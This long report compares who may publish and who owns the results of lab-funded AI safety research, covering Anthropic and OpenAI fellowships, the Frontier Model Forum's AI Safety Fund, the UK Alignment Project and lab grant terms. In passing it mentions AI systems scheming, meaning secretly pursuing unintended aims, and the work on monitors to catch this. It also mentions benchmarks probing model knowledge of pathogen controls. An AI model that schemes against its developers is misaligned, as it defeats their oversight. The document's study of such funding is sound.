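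The timing of OpenAI's announcement drew some suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* points out that it came hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation reporting that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams and removed safety from the main activities listed in its tax filings. OpenAI and Constellation must have prepared the program before that day, since applicants could already apply, but OpenAI may have chosen the date with the article in mind. If OpenAI wanted the fellowship to improve its reputation on safety, public papers would help more than private ones, although a paper that exposed a serious fault in its own models would help little.

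### The two fellowships side by side

| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Contracting party | An unnamed "third-party talent partner" in the US in 2025; not stated for 2026 | Not stated |
| Output | A public output, such as a paper, as a goal | A substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, as an expectation; publication not mentioned |
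| Access | Mainly public APIs and open-source models | API credits and other resources; no internal systems |
| Mentors | Anthropic researchers, who pitch the projects | OpenAI safety and alignment staff |
| Duration | Four months, with a possible extension; several cohorts a year | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027; one pilot cohort |
| Pay | $3,850 a week for the 2026 safety cohorts | $3,850 a week, according to Scholars World and Particle.news |
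| Computing | About $15,000 a month | Up to about $15,000 a month, according to the same two sources |
| Constellation's role | Handled applications for the 2026 safety and security fellows; runs the Berkeley workspace | Provides the workspace and answers applicants' questions |

Fellows are paid enough that they don't need a university job alongside the program. OpenAI's fellowship would pay about $80,000 over its 21 working weeks. Rumage calculates that Anthropic's would pay a little over $65,000 for four months, compared with the $2,100 a week it offered its first cohort.

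In a reposted listing for economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027, Anthropic offers $4,615 a week, while WFH.team lists $3,850 for machine learning and reinforcement learning fellows in the same cohort. Either the economists earn more or Anthropic raised its pay again between the two versions. The economics listing also gives a rate in euros, even though fellows must still live in the United States, Britain or Canada. Its sentence on public output is almost the same as in the other streams, but it omits "empirical" from the description of the project.

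Anthropic's program has the better publicly stated terms on publication. It has called for public output in every edition since 2025, and past fellows have published papers. OpenAI's terms do not describe the expected output as public, and its program has no publication record yet because fellows have until February 2027 to finish their work. However, OpenAI has stated more clearly that fellows will work outside its systems, which lowers the risk that a confidentiality clause would affect their results. Before signing with either program, an applicant should ask who the employer is, whether the contract defines confidential information to include the fellow's own results, and whether anyone must consent before a paper is posted.

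## What does the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund require?

The AI Safety Fund scored applicants on how openly they planned to release their work, but it has not publicly said that winners must publish. Any such requirement would be in the grant agreement, but a search found no readable copy. The fund also promised applicants that it was independent of the labs that paid for it. That promise became harder to rely on in 2025, when the fund's outside administrator closed and the labs' industry body took over.

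### Two rounds of grants

Besides the four labs, the original donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Eric Schmidt, who also backed OpenAI's Fast Grants. The Forum's pages about the fund don't break the total down by donor, so it is unclear how much of the money came from the labs.

The Meridian Institute, the fund's administrator, planned a call for proposals within a few months, according to *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). Instead, the first grants went to researchers the fund had invited to apply, who were to develop new ways of testing the capabilities and risks of frontier models. The open calls came more than a year after the launch.

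According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in the first round, an average of about $330,000 each, and over $5.2 million to 11 in the second, an average of about $470,000. Applicants to the second round could answer any of three calls.

| Call | Opened | Deadline | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 18 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | $600,000 |
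| Cybersecurity | 18 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | $600,000 |
| AI agents and synthetic media | 16 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | $500,000 |

Projects could last a year at most. Academic groups, nonprofits, independent researchers and "for-profit mission-driven entities" could all apply, and the fund received over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 winners, only four of which are universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. The others include research groups such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI, and at least one company, Nemesys Insights LLC.

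This mix makes the contract more important than it was for OpenAI's Fast Grants, which went mostly to academics with their own reasons to publish. A company may gain little from a paper and may prefer to sell what it has built.

The fund mostly paid for research on models that developers had already released. This was a condition of the first round and of the cybersecurity and agents calls, while the biosecurity call also allowed work on specialised tools for biological design. Grantees' results, like those of the fellows, would therefore seldom contain a lab's confidential material.

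### What the evaluators scored

The fund used the same eight criteria in all three calls: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. It published no weights or minimum scores. Accessibility, ethics and peer review are most relevant to whether the results become public.

On accessibility, the AI Safety Fund wanted the "research product" to "prioritize open accessibility through open-source licensing". An open-source licence lets anyone use, copy and change the product. This goes further than OpenAI's expectation that grantees would publish their results, since a researcher can publish a paper without releasing the code. However, "research product" is vague, since it fits a benchmark or a piece of software but might not include a paper.

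Applicants could propose limited access if open release risked harm or compromised someone's privacy, but they had to justify it. The fund did not list a funder's commercial interests or reputation as a reason. It also did not define "harm", although in calls about biological and cyber attacks the obvious meaning is misuse. Because the applicant proposed the limit, the exception did not let the funder impose one later. Applicants did have to predict how dangerous their results would be before doing the research.

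The topics in the biosecurity call show why the fund needed an exception. The fund invited tests of whether models know where laboratories store dangerous pathogens and how to get around the controls on them. Publishing the answers to such a test would help an attacker. But the fund also invited methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model, which other researchers can check best when the code is open. Evaluators could therefore reasonably have given full marks to both a proposal for a closed product and a proposal for an open one.

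Two earlier grants led to products with restricted or delayed release. The Frontier Model Forum reported in *Latest from the FMF*, posted in June 2025, that SecureBio had finished a benchmark of 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. The dataset was available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers in the field. Nemesys Insights had written about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but that dataset and the papers about it were awaiting an "information hazard review", a check for details that could help someone cause harm. The Forum repeated that sentence in its annual report six months later, although it may have copied the old text. It did not say who was doing the review or when it would end.

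For the ethics criterion, applicants had to explain how they would secure sensitive data and results, and who would have access to them. They also needed a "clear protocol" for security-sensitive findings, especially unexpected ones. For example, if a model being tested for hacking skills found a working attack on widely used software, a sensible protocol might be to tell the software's maker and wait for a fix before publishing.

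The fund left the steps to the applicant. It did not ask researchers to notify the fund or the lab whose model they were testing, and it set no waiting period. An applicant could still have offered to notify the lab before publishing, as security researchers often do with companies whose products they break. The researcher would then have proposed their own pre-publication review, and would have been bound by it if the grant agreement incorporated the application, as DSIT's agreement does.

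For peer review, the fund wanted a "robust plan" for getting feedback from other researchers, using it and letting the scientific community validate the findings. Grantees might have met this requirement with a workshop or a preprint instead of a journal submission. A team that planned to keep everything secret would have struggled to score well, because other scientists can't validate findings they never see. A team with dangerous results could have offered to show them to a small group of vetted experts.

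Evaluators used these criteria to score proposals when the fund chose its grantees, and the criteria created no duties after the award. A team that promised an open-source benchmark, won a grant and then kept the benchmark private would have broken no rule in the calls. A proposal with a poor plan for accessibility could also have won on its other strengths.

Grantees who wanted more money had a reason to keep their promises. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights produced benchmarks with earlier grants, and both received money again in the second round. But the hope of another grant can also make a researcher reluctant to publish something the fund's manager would dislike.

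The fund made its firmest public commitment to openness before its three calls. In the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, posted in April 2024, the administrator wrote that research outcomes "will be publicly available on the website". This was a promise about the fund's own website, but the fund could keep it only if grantees gave it something to post, so the first-round agreements may have included a term about this. On the scale of publication terms, the statement is at most an expectation, and the fund did not repeat it in the later calls.

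### The grant agreement

The fund's calls for proposals linked to a template grant agreement that applicants had to confirm they could sign. No readable copy has turned up, so its clauses on publication, confidentiality and ownership are unknown. The file name included "Round2", which suggests that first-round grantees signed a different version.

Asking for this confirmation so early meant that everyone started from the same text, but a university's contract office had only nine weeks to study the agreement in the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls, and less than seven in the agents call. A university that objected to a clause after winning would have been going back on its confirmation.

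The calls gave credit for open-source plans, so the template is unlikely to include a blanket confidentiality clause, because forbidding grantees to publish would have defeated the fund's purpose. The open-source criterion also suggests that the funders did not intend to keep exclusive rights to what grantees made. Nothing in the calls rules out a period for the fund to review manuscripts or a duty to publish.

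The fund directly addressed confidentiality only for applications. It said it might pass strong proposals to other philanthropists and asked applicants whether they would allow this.

Even a copy of the template might not match what the 11 grantees signed. The fund posted it in 2024, when Meridian was in charge, and the Forum made the awards a year later. The Forum presumably had to change at least the name of the funding party, and it could have changed other terms too.

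### Protections against the funders' influence

The fund's main protection was its outside administrator, which the institute and the Forum both called Meridian Prime. The calls appeared under that name. Meridian ran the competition, so the labs did not have to choose the researchers who would study their models. If Meridian also signed the agreements, a lab that disliked a grantee's paper would have had no contract of its own to enforce against the author.

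Meridian was never fully separate from the labs, however. At the launch, it said it would work with the Forum to draw on its member companies' expertise, and that the Forum would share news about the fund. It also planned an Advisory Board with "a range of perspectives" to help set the fund's priorities. As of April 2024, an Advisory Committee was to advise on further ways to share funded work. Neither announcement named anyone on these bodies, so it is unclear whether the labs' staff had a say in how widely the fund promoted a result.

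The fund also posted a conflict-of-interest policy as a separate file, but no readable copy of it has turned up either. Applicants had to comply with the policy, so it may have excluded, for example, people employed by a donor. Whether it also covered the evaluators matters more for the fund's independence, since an evaluator with a stake in a lab could mark down a proposal that threatened that lab. The fund probably had some written rules for its evaluators, because two of the calls have a leftover footer from a May 2024 draft of its terms of reference for what seems to be a technical review.

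The last protection was a promise, made in every AI Safety Fund call, that critical views of the funders would not rule out an award. Each call also claimed that the Fund was independent of its funders. Read strictly, the promise means only that evaluators would not reject critics automatically. They could still have given a critic a lower score, although none of the eight criteria gave them grounds to. The promise also covered proposals and not results, so it didn't protect a grantee whose project looked harmless at the start but produced a paper that embarrassed the funders.

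### The Forum takes over

After Meridian announced its closure in June 2025, the Forum began managing the fund directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes the Forum as a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for nonprofit business leagues and trade associations. Its member companies, whose models the grantees study, fund its work through fees, and their representatives make up its board.

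The annual report lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least four of them work in policy or public affairs, so they might have to deal with the consequences of a damaging paper. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum in May 2024, are not among the fund's listed donors but now help to oversee the organisation that manages it.

In an earlier edition of its page about the fund, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that Meridian Prime administered the fund "independently". The Forum now writes that it has managed the fund "directly" since Meridian's announcement. Both editions describe the research as independent, which is still accurate in the sense that the researchers work outside the labs. But the calls had also claimed that the fund itself was independent of its funders, which is hard to claim for a fund run by a body that four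 of those funders founded and help to oversee.

In a transition notice that survives in an unofficial copy of its former website, the AI Safety Fund presented the change as an improvement, citing the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to direct research money towards new safety priorities. People who know what the labs struggle with can probably choose more useful projects, but an outside administrator is valuable because it lacks that close connection.

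How much the change matters depends partly on whether the board approves individual grants or only oversees the organisation. The Forum has not said whether board members see proposals, progress reports or drafts. The member companies are also competitors, so a paper that exposes a fault in one company's model might suit the others. They would be more likely to all dislike a finding that their models share a weakness, or one that strengthens the case for regulation.

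Nothing in the second-round projects suggests that the Forum avoided subjects whose results could embarrass a donor. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A University of Illinois project tests the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer. However, Meridian wrote the calls, and its evaluators may have chosen these projects before the Forum took over.

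It is unclear who chose the second-round grantees. Proposals were due in January 2025, Meridian announced its closure in June, and the Forum awarded the grants in November. The Forum said that the winners came through "a rigorous review process" but did not say who reviewed the proposals. If Meridian's evaluators chose them, applicants got roughly the process they had been promised, but if the Forum did, a body run by the funders' representatives judged applicants to a fund that called itself independent of its funders.

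The Forum has been more specific about publication terms for a study it funds with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. The study compares beginners who use an AI model in a biology laboratory with beginners who have only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts will review all the results, and its review will determine whether and when they are published. The Forum did not say whether the AI Safety Fund is paying for the study, although it gave the fund's email address for questions.

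This is close to an approval right, but outside experts hold it rather than the funder, which should make it harder for a lab to suppress an unwelcome result. The Forum did not say who appoints the board or how long it may take. If a study found that AI helps beginners a great deal, its details could be dangerous to release and its finding would embarrass the labs, so outsiders would find it hard to tell why publication was delayed.

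The Forum's members had also begun to agree on what to disclose in this field. In March 2025, the Forum published a preliminary scheme that sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers: public, shared with trusted experts, and private. The Forum now manages biosecurity grants, but it has not told grantees to follow the scheme.

### The remaining money

The Forum put the fund's total at $12 million in its annual report, compared with "$10 million+" in earlier announcements. The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, which would leave about $2.8 million before the costs of running the fund. The remainder may be smaller, since the Forum's executive director wrote in the same report that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million through the fund.

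The Forum plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. It has published no call, criteria or timetable for these projects. Its *Publications* page lists new work up to the end of July 2026 but no news about the fund after the December 2025 announcement of the second-round grantees. The later announcement *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* does not mention the fund.

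If the Forum defines these narrow projects itself and invites researchers to do them, the grants will resemble commissioned research more than an open competition. The labs' shared priorities could then influence both which questions researchers study and who studies them. The promise that critics of the funders could still win grants appeared in calls that closed in January 2025, but it is not on the Forum's current page about the fund.

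## What terms apply when labs pay into a government-run research fund?

The terms depend on who pays each grantee. The British government has posted its agreement for the Alignment Project grants that it funds itself, and under that agreement a grantee can publish a paper without first showing it to the government or a lab. Grantees paid by a lab or another partner may sign a different agreement. A brief search found no partner's agreement, and neither the government nor OpenAI said which funder was paying which grantee when they announced the awards, so it is unclear how many of the 60 grants the posted terms cover.

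### Who pays into the fund

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is part of DSIT, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend and to stay under human control. This government institute runs the competition and deals with applicants, whereas the labs' industry body now manages the AI Safety Fund.

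UK AISI lists 16 organisations behind the fund, including four companies: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and AWS backed it from the start and seem to have given mostly computing power. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports an AWS contribution of £5 million in cloud credits, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes Anthropic's support as computing resources.

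OpenAI and Microsoft joined in 2026, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* ties their pledges to that year's AI Impact Summit. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total. If the total also counts the AWS credits, companies supplied at least £10.6 million, almost 40% of it. The value of Anthropic's and Microsoft's contributions doesn't seem to be public.

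OpenAI joined after the competition was well under way. It said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would fund more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. The researchers behind those projects had applied by 10 September 2025, when UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* named Anthropic and AWS as backers but not OpenAI or Microsoft. Applicants who wanted to avoid OpenAI's money could not have known from the guidance that they might be offered it.

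The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60, and the average grant is about £450,000. Its announcement described three of the winners. LawZero, a nonprofit, is designing an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, and physicists at Stanford are working on a more predictable way to train models. None of the three projects seems to need a lab's confidential material or to aim at exposing faults in a particular company's model, so a lab would have little reason to object to the papers.

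### What the government's agreement allows

DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* has no clause about research papers. The grantee doesn't have to submit manuscripts, wait for comments or ask for consent. Its freedom to publish therefore depends on the combined effect of three paragraphs written mainly for other purposes, which cover intellectual property (17), confidentiality (12) and publicity (22). The grantee is the host organisation, usually a university or nonprofit, because the department contracts with it and not with the individual researcher.

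Under paragraph 17, the grantee owns everything it produces during the funding period, including reports, databases and designs. The department gets a free, permanent licence to use that material "for the purpose of supporting other projects". This allows the department to publish the material, sell it and pass the licence on to others. The department could therefore release a grantee's work itself, or perhaps let a company in the coalition use it. But the licence is non-exclusive, so it doesn't stop the grantee from publishing.

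Paragraph 12 looks more threatening because the agreement defines "Confidential Information" as information that one party discloses to the other, including anything "developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities". Suppose a university team finds that a promising training method fails and describes the failure in its monthly report to the department. That result fits the definition. If paragraph 12 made the grantee keep all confidential information secret, the team would need written consent to publish the finding.

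Although the definition of confidential information is broader, the grantee must protect only confidential information "belonging to the Authority", meaning the department. Under paragraph 17, the team's result belongs to the university, which can therefore publish it.

This leaves the status of joint work unclear. UK AISI assigns each project a research sponsor from its own staff, who typically has monthly calls with the grantee. If the sponsor shares an unpublished result or writes some of the code, the grantee hasn't produced that material, so paragraph 17 doesn't give it to the grantee. It may well belong to the department, in which case publishing it would require written consent. Paragraph 12 does let the grantee use ideas and know-how it picks up during the project in its normal work, provided it doesn't disclose the department's confidential information. A sponsor who is a co-author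 would presumably arrange consent, so the problem would arise mainly if the two sides fell out.

The agreement also defines "Publication" as any announcement, comment or publication of publicity material by the grantee about the funded work or the department, but no clause uses the term. A clause requiring approval for every "Publication" could have been a broad veto, at least over press releases and public comments. The definition is probably left over from another template, since the posted document has other signs of hasty editing. Several cross-references point to a nonexistent "paragraph 0", and the margin still contains a drafter's question to a colleague about whether to change the section on defaults. The department may have corrected the text before anyone signed it, so a grantee should check whether the final version has a clause that uses the term.

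Paragraph 22 places only light requirements on papers. The grantee must acknowledge the department's support in any materials that refer to the funded work, and publicity material must carry the department's logo. The department may publicise details of the project using the grantee's application and monitoring reports. Because paragraph 12 expressly imposes secrecy only on the grantee, the department could in theory announce a finding before the researchers publish it. It has little reason to do this, but a cautious team might leave its most important result out of a monthly report until a preprint is ready.

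The department also lets grantees charge the cost of "publishing and publicising the results" to grants that its manager classes as research. These grantees can also spend grant money on giving evidence to parliamentary committees, but not on lobbying.

### Whether a grantee has to publish

The standard terms don't require anyone to publish, but the project-specific parts of an agreement could. The department pays monthly in arrears against agreed deliverables. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists research papers as acceptable deliverables, along with code, experiments and prototypes. If a grantee doesn't produce a paper that was an agreed deliverable, the department can refuse the corresponding payment.

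A grantee's application could also oblige it to disseminate its findings, because DSIT's agreement incorporates the application and one of the five selection criteria was how applicants would disseminate their findings. If the application conflicts with the grant letter, the terms and conditions or the other annexes, those documents take precedence.

The template has no terms on publication, which favours the researcher because the grantee owns the results and no clause gives the department a say over the paper.

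Grantees must also send UK AISI a final report on their findings. UK AISI reviews the report to see whether the project achieved its agreed outcomes, but has not committed to publishing it. If a project ends without a paper, its results may therefore reach only the government.

### How the department could still apply pressure

Even without a veto, a funder can penalize a grantee financially for an unwelcome paper. Under paragraph 23, the department can suspend the grant, end it or demand all the money back if an employee of the grantee "brings the Authority into disrepute" during the funding period. The grantee must also report at once any event that could damage the reputation of the department or the project. If the department thinks a problem can be fixed, it has to give the grantee a reasonable chance to fix it first.

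The department can end a grant without a reason by giving 30 working days' notice, and the grantee can also end it with the same notice. The grantee would then have to return any unspent money. Because the department pays in arrears, the grantee could also have costs that the department has not yet covered.

These clauses protect the government's reputation, and no lab can invoke them. A team that found a serious fault in an OpenAI model would have less to fear from them than a team that found one in a system the government had bought. The disrepute clause also stops covering the grantee's conduct when the funding period ends. UK AISI recommended that projects it funds directly last four to six months, so many papers will appear after that point.

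The government has its own reason to stay on good terms with the labs. In *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI tells potential recruits that it has "priority access to top models". It needs the labs' cooperation for that access, so officials might prefer that a grantee soften a harsh paper. The agreement gives them no power to insist, but a research sponsor could raise the matter on a monthly call.

### The warning on the first page

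DSIT warns on the first page of the agreement that the terms apply only to projects the department funds. Applicants funded by a partner "may receive separate agreements, which may contain different terms and conditions". The paragraphs on ownership, confidentiality and publicity may therefore not apply to these grantees. A partner could use the same text, or add a review period or a right to refuse publication.

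UK AISI's *How to apply* repeats the warning and refers to other funders issuing terms "as part of their GFA", or grant funding agreement, which suggests that at least some partners sign agreements directly with grantees. Companies that apply face additional terms set by the partners and may receive venture capital in exchange for shares instead of a grant. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* promises to pay host organisations "under its standard terms and conditions for projects", where "its" could refer to the fund or to the host.

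At a webinar on 11 August 2025, applicants asked whether funders would have to pre-approve research outputs and whether publications needed any approval. One applicant mentioned that there seemed to be several funders in the background. UK AISI answered that restrictions would be decided case by case, depending on the source of the money and the type of project. It expected its normal reporting rules to apply to most grants, but said projects with venture capital might have to consider commercial or sensitive information. It told applicants to clarify any requirements with their funder before releasing results, and to check with their research sponsor if they expected to publish.

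UK AISI posted these answers on 13 August, the last day it accepted questions, so applicants had almost no time to ask for more detail. Its advice doesn't give funders a right to approve publications, because a funder can forbid publication only if the contract allows it. But UK AISI evidently did not want to promise that no partner's contract would allow it. Even for grantees on the government's own terms, asking the sponsor before publishing could become a customary form of pre-publication review.

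UK AISI said in its FAQ that recipients own what they develop and that "the Alignment Project" receives a licence. Under the agreement, the licence goes to the department. If the FAQ is accurate, every backer, including the labs, might have a licence, but it is more likely that the FAQ is loosely worded.

| | Grantee paid by DSIT | Grantee paid by a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Template posted online | None found |
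| Ownership | Grantee owns the results, and DSIT gets a licence | The same, according to the FAQ, but the contract could differ |
| Consent before publishing | None, except for the department's own confidential information | Decided case by case |
| Negotiation | Not possible | "Typically" not possible, according to the FAQ |

### Which grantees the labs' money reaches

Researchers funded by OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project may not have a contract with OpenAI. The company described the contribution as a grant to the project and said that Renaissance Philanthropy, another of the fund's backers, "is supporting the grant's administration". Renaissance might pass the money to the government, in which case grantees might sign the standard agreement, or it might pay grantees itself under its own terms. Either way, the money would reach researchers through an intermediary, which would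 make it harder for OpenAI to block a paper unless it had negotiated that power with the intermediary.

OpenAI also said that its funding does not influence the selection process. This is plausible, because reviewers had already assessed the proposals when OpenAI joined. But UK AISI let each funder score applications by its own criteria, and OpenAI did not say whether it helped choose which of the vetted projects its money would support. Transformer points out that Zico Kolter, one of the fund's expert advisers, sits on OpenAI's board. The advisers guide the fund's research direction, and nothing suggests that they influence grantees' papers.

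UK AISI didn't say in its announcement who pays for which project. The full list of awardees, a separate document, might show this. A paper's acknowledgements could also help, since DSIT's grantees must credit the department, although a partner could ask its grantees for the same credit.

A grantee may also be subject to a lab's terms without receiving its cash. UK AISI says it can offer cloud computing and API credits, and credits for a lab's models normally come with the lab's customer terms. A team's salaries could therefore be covered by the government's agreement and its experiments by OpenAI's or Anthropic's usage policy. If a lab offers a DSIT grantee money for the same project, the grantee must tell the department the amount and source, and the department can refuse to let it accept.

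### What a government administrator adds

The main advantage for applicants is that they could read the government's contract before applying, which applicants to Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships apparently could not do. The drawback is that the department won't negotiate its terms, so a university contract office that dislikes a clause can only advise against signing.

The government is also answerable to the public in ways that a company is not. Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to DSIT, and paragraph 13 lets the department release information about a grant without consulting the grantee. Grantees consent in advance to the department publishing their agreements, with confidential parts removed. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, can audit a grantee's use of the money for up to seven years after the grant ends.

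A journalist or researcher could use these rules to ask the department for any partner agreements it holds and for a list of who funds each project, but nobody could make a similar request to OpenAI or Anthropic. The department might not hold the agreements, and the contract gives it the final say on whether an exemption applies.

DSIT let each funder set its own conditions rather than follow the government's, perhaps because that made it easier to bring in so many different organisations. It could have required every backer to use one agreement, or at least to leave publication to the researcher.

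The government may not be able to change this for some time. When UK AISI announced the first grantees, it planned to open another round in the summer of 2026. It has since closed applications and said it is unlikely to run a similar program this year, though it expects to run other academic grant programs.

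## Who owns the results, the code and the data?

The researcher or the researcher's employer usually owns the results, code and data. The contracts for Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety fellowships don't appear to be public, but both companies have posted rules for some related programs. Neither company claims the research results in these rules, though the rules often leave open who owns them. A lab that pays in credits also promises that the customer owns the model's answers, but it limits what the customer can do with them.

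### What a safety project produces

Suppose a doctoral student studies whether AI models hide their mistakes. After a year she has a paper, the code for her tests, a dataset of 5,000 model answers labelled by hand, and a small model she trained to detect hidden mistakes. She may also have an invention, if her detection method is new enough to patent.

Copyright covers the wording of the paper and the code, but not the finding, which anyone can repeat once the student publishes it. Copyright may also cover her selection and labels in the dataset, and British and EU law can add a separate right in the database. The law on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is unsettled, and developers mostly protect their weights with secrecy and licences. If the student started from someone else's downloadable model, its licence also limits what she can release.

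Patents can delay a paper, because in much of the world an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent generally loses the chance to get one. An owner who wants a patent therefore has a reason to ask the authors to wait.

### Ownership under a gift, a contract and a stipend

When a university receives an unrestricted gift, its policy determines who owns the results. Policies vary, but universities commonly let academics keep the copyright in their papers while claiming patentable inventions, and sometimes software. So OpenAI probably had no say in who owned the results funded by most of the Fast Grants money.

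Under a sponsored research agreement, the university often owns what its staff create, and the sponsor gets a licence or the first chance to negotiate one. A sponsor that contributes its own staff or materials can ask for more rights.

People who aren't employees generally own what they write until they sign it away, even if they receive a stipend. Anthropic said its fellows would not officially be its employees, so to own a fellow's code it would need a contract with the fellow or the fellow's employer.

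Mentors complicate this, because Anthropic presumably owns what its staff write. If a mentor and a fellow write a program together, they may create a joint work. In the United States, a co-owner can normally publish a joint work, or license it non-exclusively, without asking the others, but in Britain a co-owner normally needs their consent. A fellow in Berkeley could therefore be freer to release code than a fellow in London, unless their contracts cover this.

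### Why an owner may not be free to publish

A person who owns a piece of work can stop others from copying it, but may also have promised to keep it confidential. For example, Thinking Machines Lab claims no ownership of its grantees' research but requires its approval for nearly any paper that draws on its services.

OpenAI's Services Agreement, its standard contract for business and API customers, is a milder case. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI gives customers any rights it has in the model's answers, but its security audit reports remain confidential. The student could publish the 5,000 answers, which she owns, but not a paragraph from an audit report that OpenAI sent her.

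People can also publish work on things they don't own. The student doesn't own the model she downloaded, but she can normally publish what she found in it. An academic who has signed over the copyright in an article to a journal can still lecture on the findings.

Ownership matters more for code and data than for the paper, because releasing them under an open-source licence requires the owner's permission. If a fellow's employer owns the code, the fellow might be free to publish the paper but unable to post the code that other researchers need to check its results.

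### What the posted program rules cover

The grant programs below cover cybersecurity, natural science, teenagers' use of AI and industrial policy, which are adjacent to alignment work. Their rules are public and show what Anthropic and OpenAI ask of outsiders they fund, though the companies' safety contracts may differ.

Under OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program terms, applicants keep ownership of all intellectual property "in your proposal". An applicant who proposes a tool for finding software flaws keeps the rights to the description, but no clause mentions the tool itself.

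That gap probably favours the grantee. In the United States, transferring a copyright or a patent generally requires a written document, so OpenAI wouldn't own the results just because the terms don't mention ownership. The terms also give OpenAI no express licence to use them. OpenAI describes the program as being for research "intended to be released and distributed for maximal public benefit and sharing", but only to explain why applicants shouldn't send it confidential information, so a grantee who published nothing would not obviously breach the terms.

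OpenAI can end a grantee's participation if it decides the project exposes anyone to "risk of liability or harm". A team that built a dangerous hacking tool could lose its grant this way but would still own the tool.

Anthropic's *AI for Science program* provides free API credits for scientific projects, particularly in the life sciences. In the official rules, last updated in August 2026, Anthropic does not claim the results or require anyone to publish them. The ordinary terms of service for researchers' accounts govern how Anthropic may use what they send to the model and what it returns.

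The rules do give Anthropic some rights over information about the researchers, who have to take part in surveys and interviews run with Anthropic's tools. Anthropic may keep and study the interview transcripts, and may publish anonymized and aggregated findings from the researchers' participation. If a biologist described an unpublished experiment in an interview, Anthropic could therefore analyse that description. Removing the biologist's name wouldn't necessarily hide the idea, so it would be prudent to save such details for the paper.

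Applicants also accept that Anthropic may already have developed something similar to their application, and waive any claim based on the similarity. As far as the law allows, they give up the right to seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. A researcher who objected to how Anthropic used an interview could seek money instead, but Anthropic limits its liability to the value of the credits or $1,000, whichever is less.

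OpenAI has been more explicit about independence in its newest program. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers $5 million for research on people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. One criterion is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable to providers of AI products". This goes further than the AI Safety Fund's promise not to rule out critics, because it concerns the findings and not only the applicant's opinions.

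But it is a test for applicants, and OpenAI makes no matching promise about how it will treat an unfavourable result. OpenAI's reviewers, a panel of "internal experts and advisors", will also consider how well a project complements the company's internal research agenda. They may prefer studies involving ChatGPT.

Grantees must send OpenAI an interim update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and OpenAI expects a final report. It "strongly" encourages grantees to publish but says that publication is not a condition of funding. This is weaker than the expectation it set for Fast Grants, and OpenAI could be the only reader of a project's results.

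OpenAI didn't say who will own the data or whether it can reuse the reports. It will presumably want permission to use the reports, because it wants the evidence to inform AI products for teenagers. These terms may be in the grant agreement, award letter or "other documentation" that OpenAI can require winners to accept. Applications closed on 6 October, and OpenAI plans to notify the winners by 13 November.

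OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), a call for policy research, also has no terms on who owns the outputs. Applicants had to list expected outputs, such as reports, datasets and tools, and OpenAI wanted these to contribute to public understanding.

### When a lab pays in credits

OpenAI gives some grants in money and others in API credits. The customer terms that come with the credits apply even if the program has no rules on ownership.

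Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's Services Agreement both let the customer keep its inputs and own the outputs. Under American law, machine-written text with no human author generally has no copyright, so this promise mainly means that the company won't claim the outputs. Anthropic transfers any rights it has in them only if the customer complies with its terms, which a jailbreak researcher might not. But it also disclaims any rights it receives in the same material, so the condition probably makes little difference.

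The "customer" may not be the person who ran the experiment. Anthropic recommends that research programs with many collaborators open a single account and share the credits. The account holder would then own all the model's answers as far as Anthropic is concerned, and the collaborators would need their own agreement on who can release the data. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* ties credits to the account and institution named in the application. A researcher who moves to another university has to apply again, and may also need the old university's permission to use the data already collected.

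The labs can keep copies of some of this material. Anthropic may not train models on a customer's content unless the customer opts in, as its *Service Specific Terms* allow. It may keep inputs and outputs from models it designates as "Covered Models" and review them for safety, even if it had agreed to different retention terms with the customer. OpenAI may keep content that breaks its restrictions, which include a ban on bypassing safety measures. A researcher who collected successful jailbreaks could therefore own the dataset while the lab kept a copy.

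Both companies can also use customers' feedback. If a researcher sends OpenAI a method for blocking a jailbreak, OpenAI can probably build it into its products without paying, but the researcher can still publish the method.

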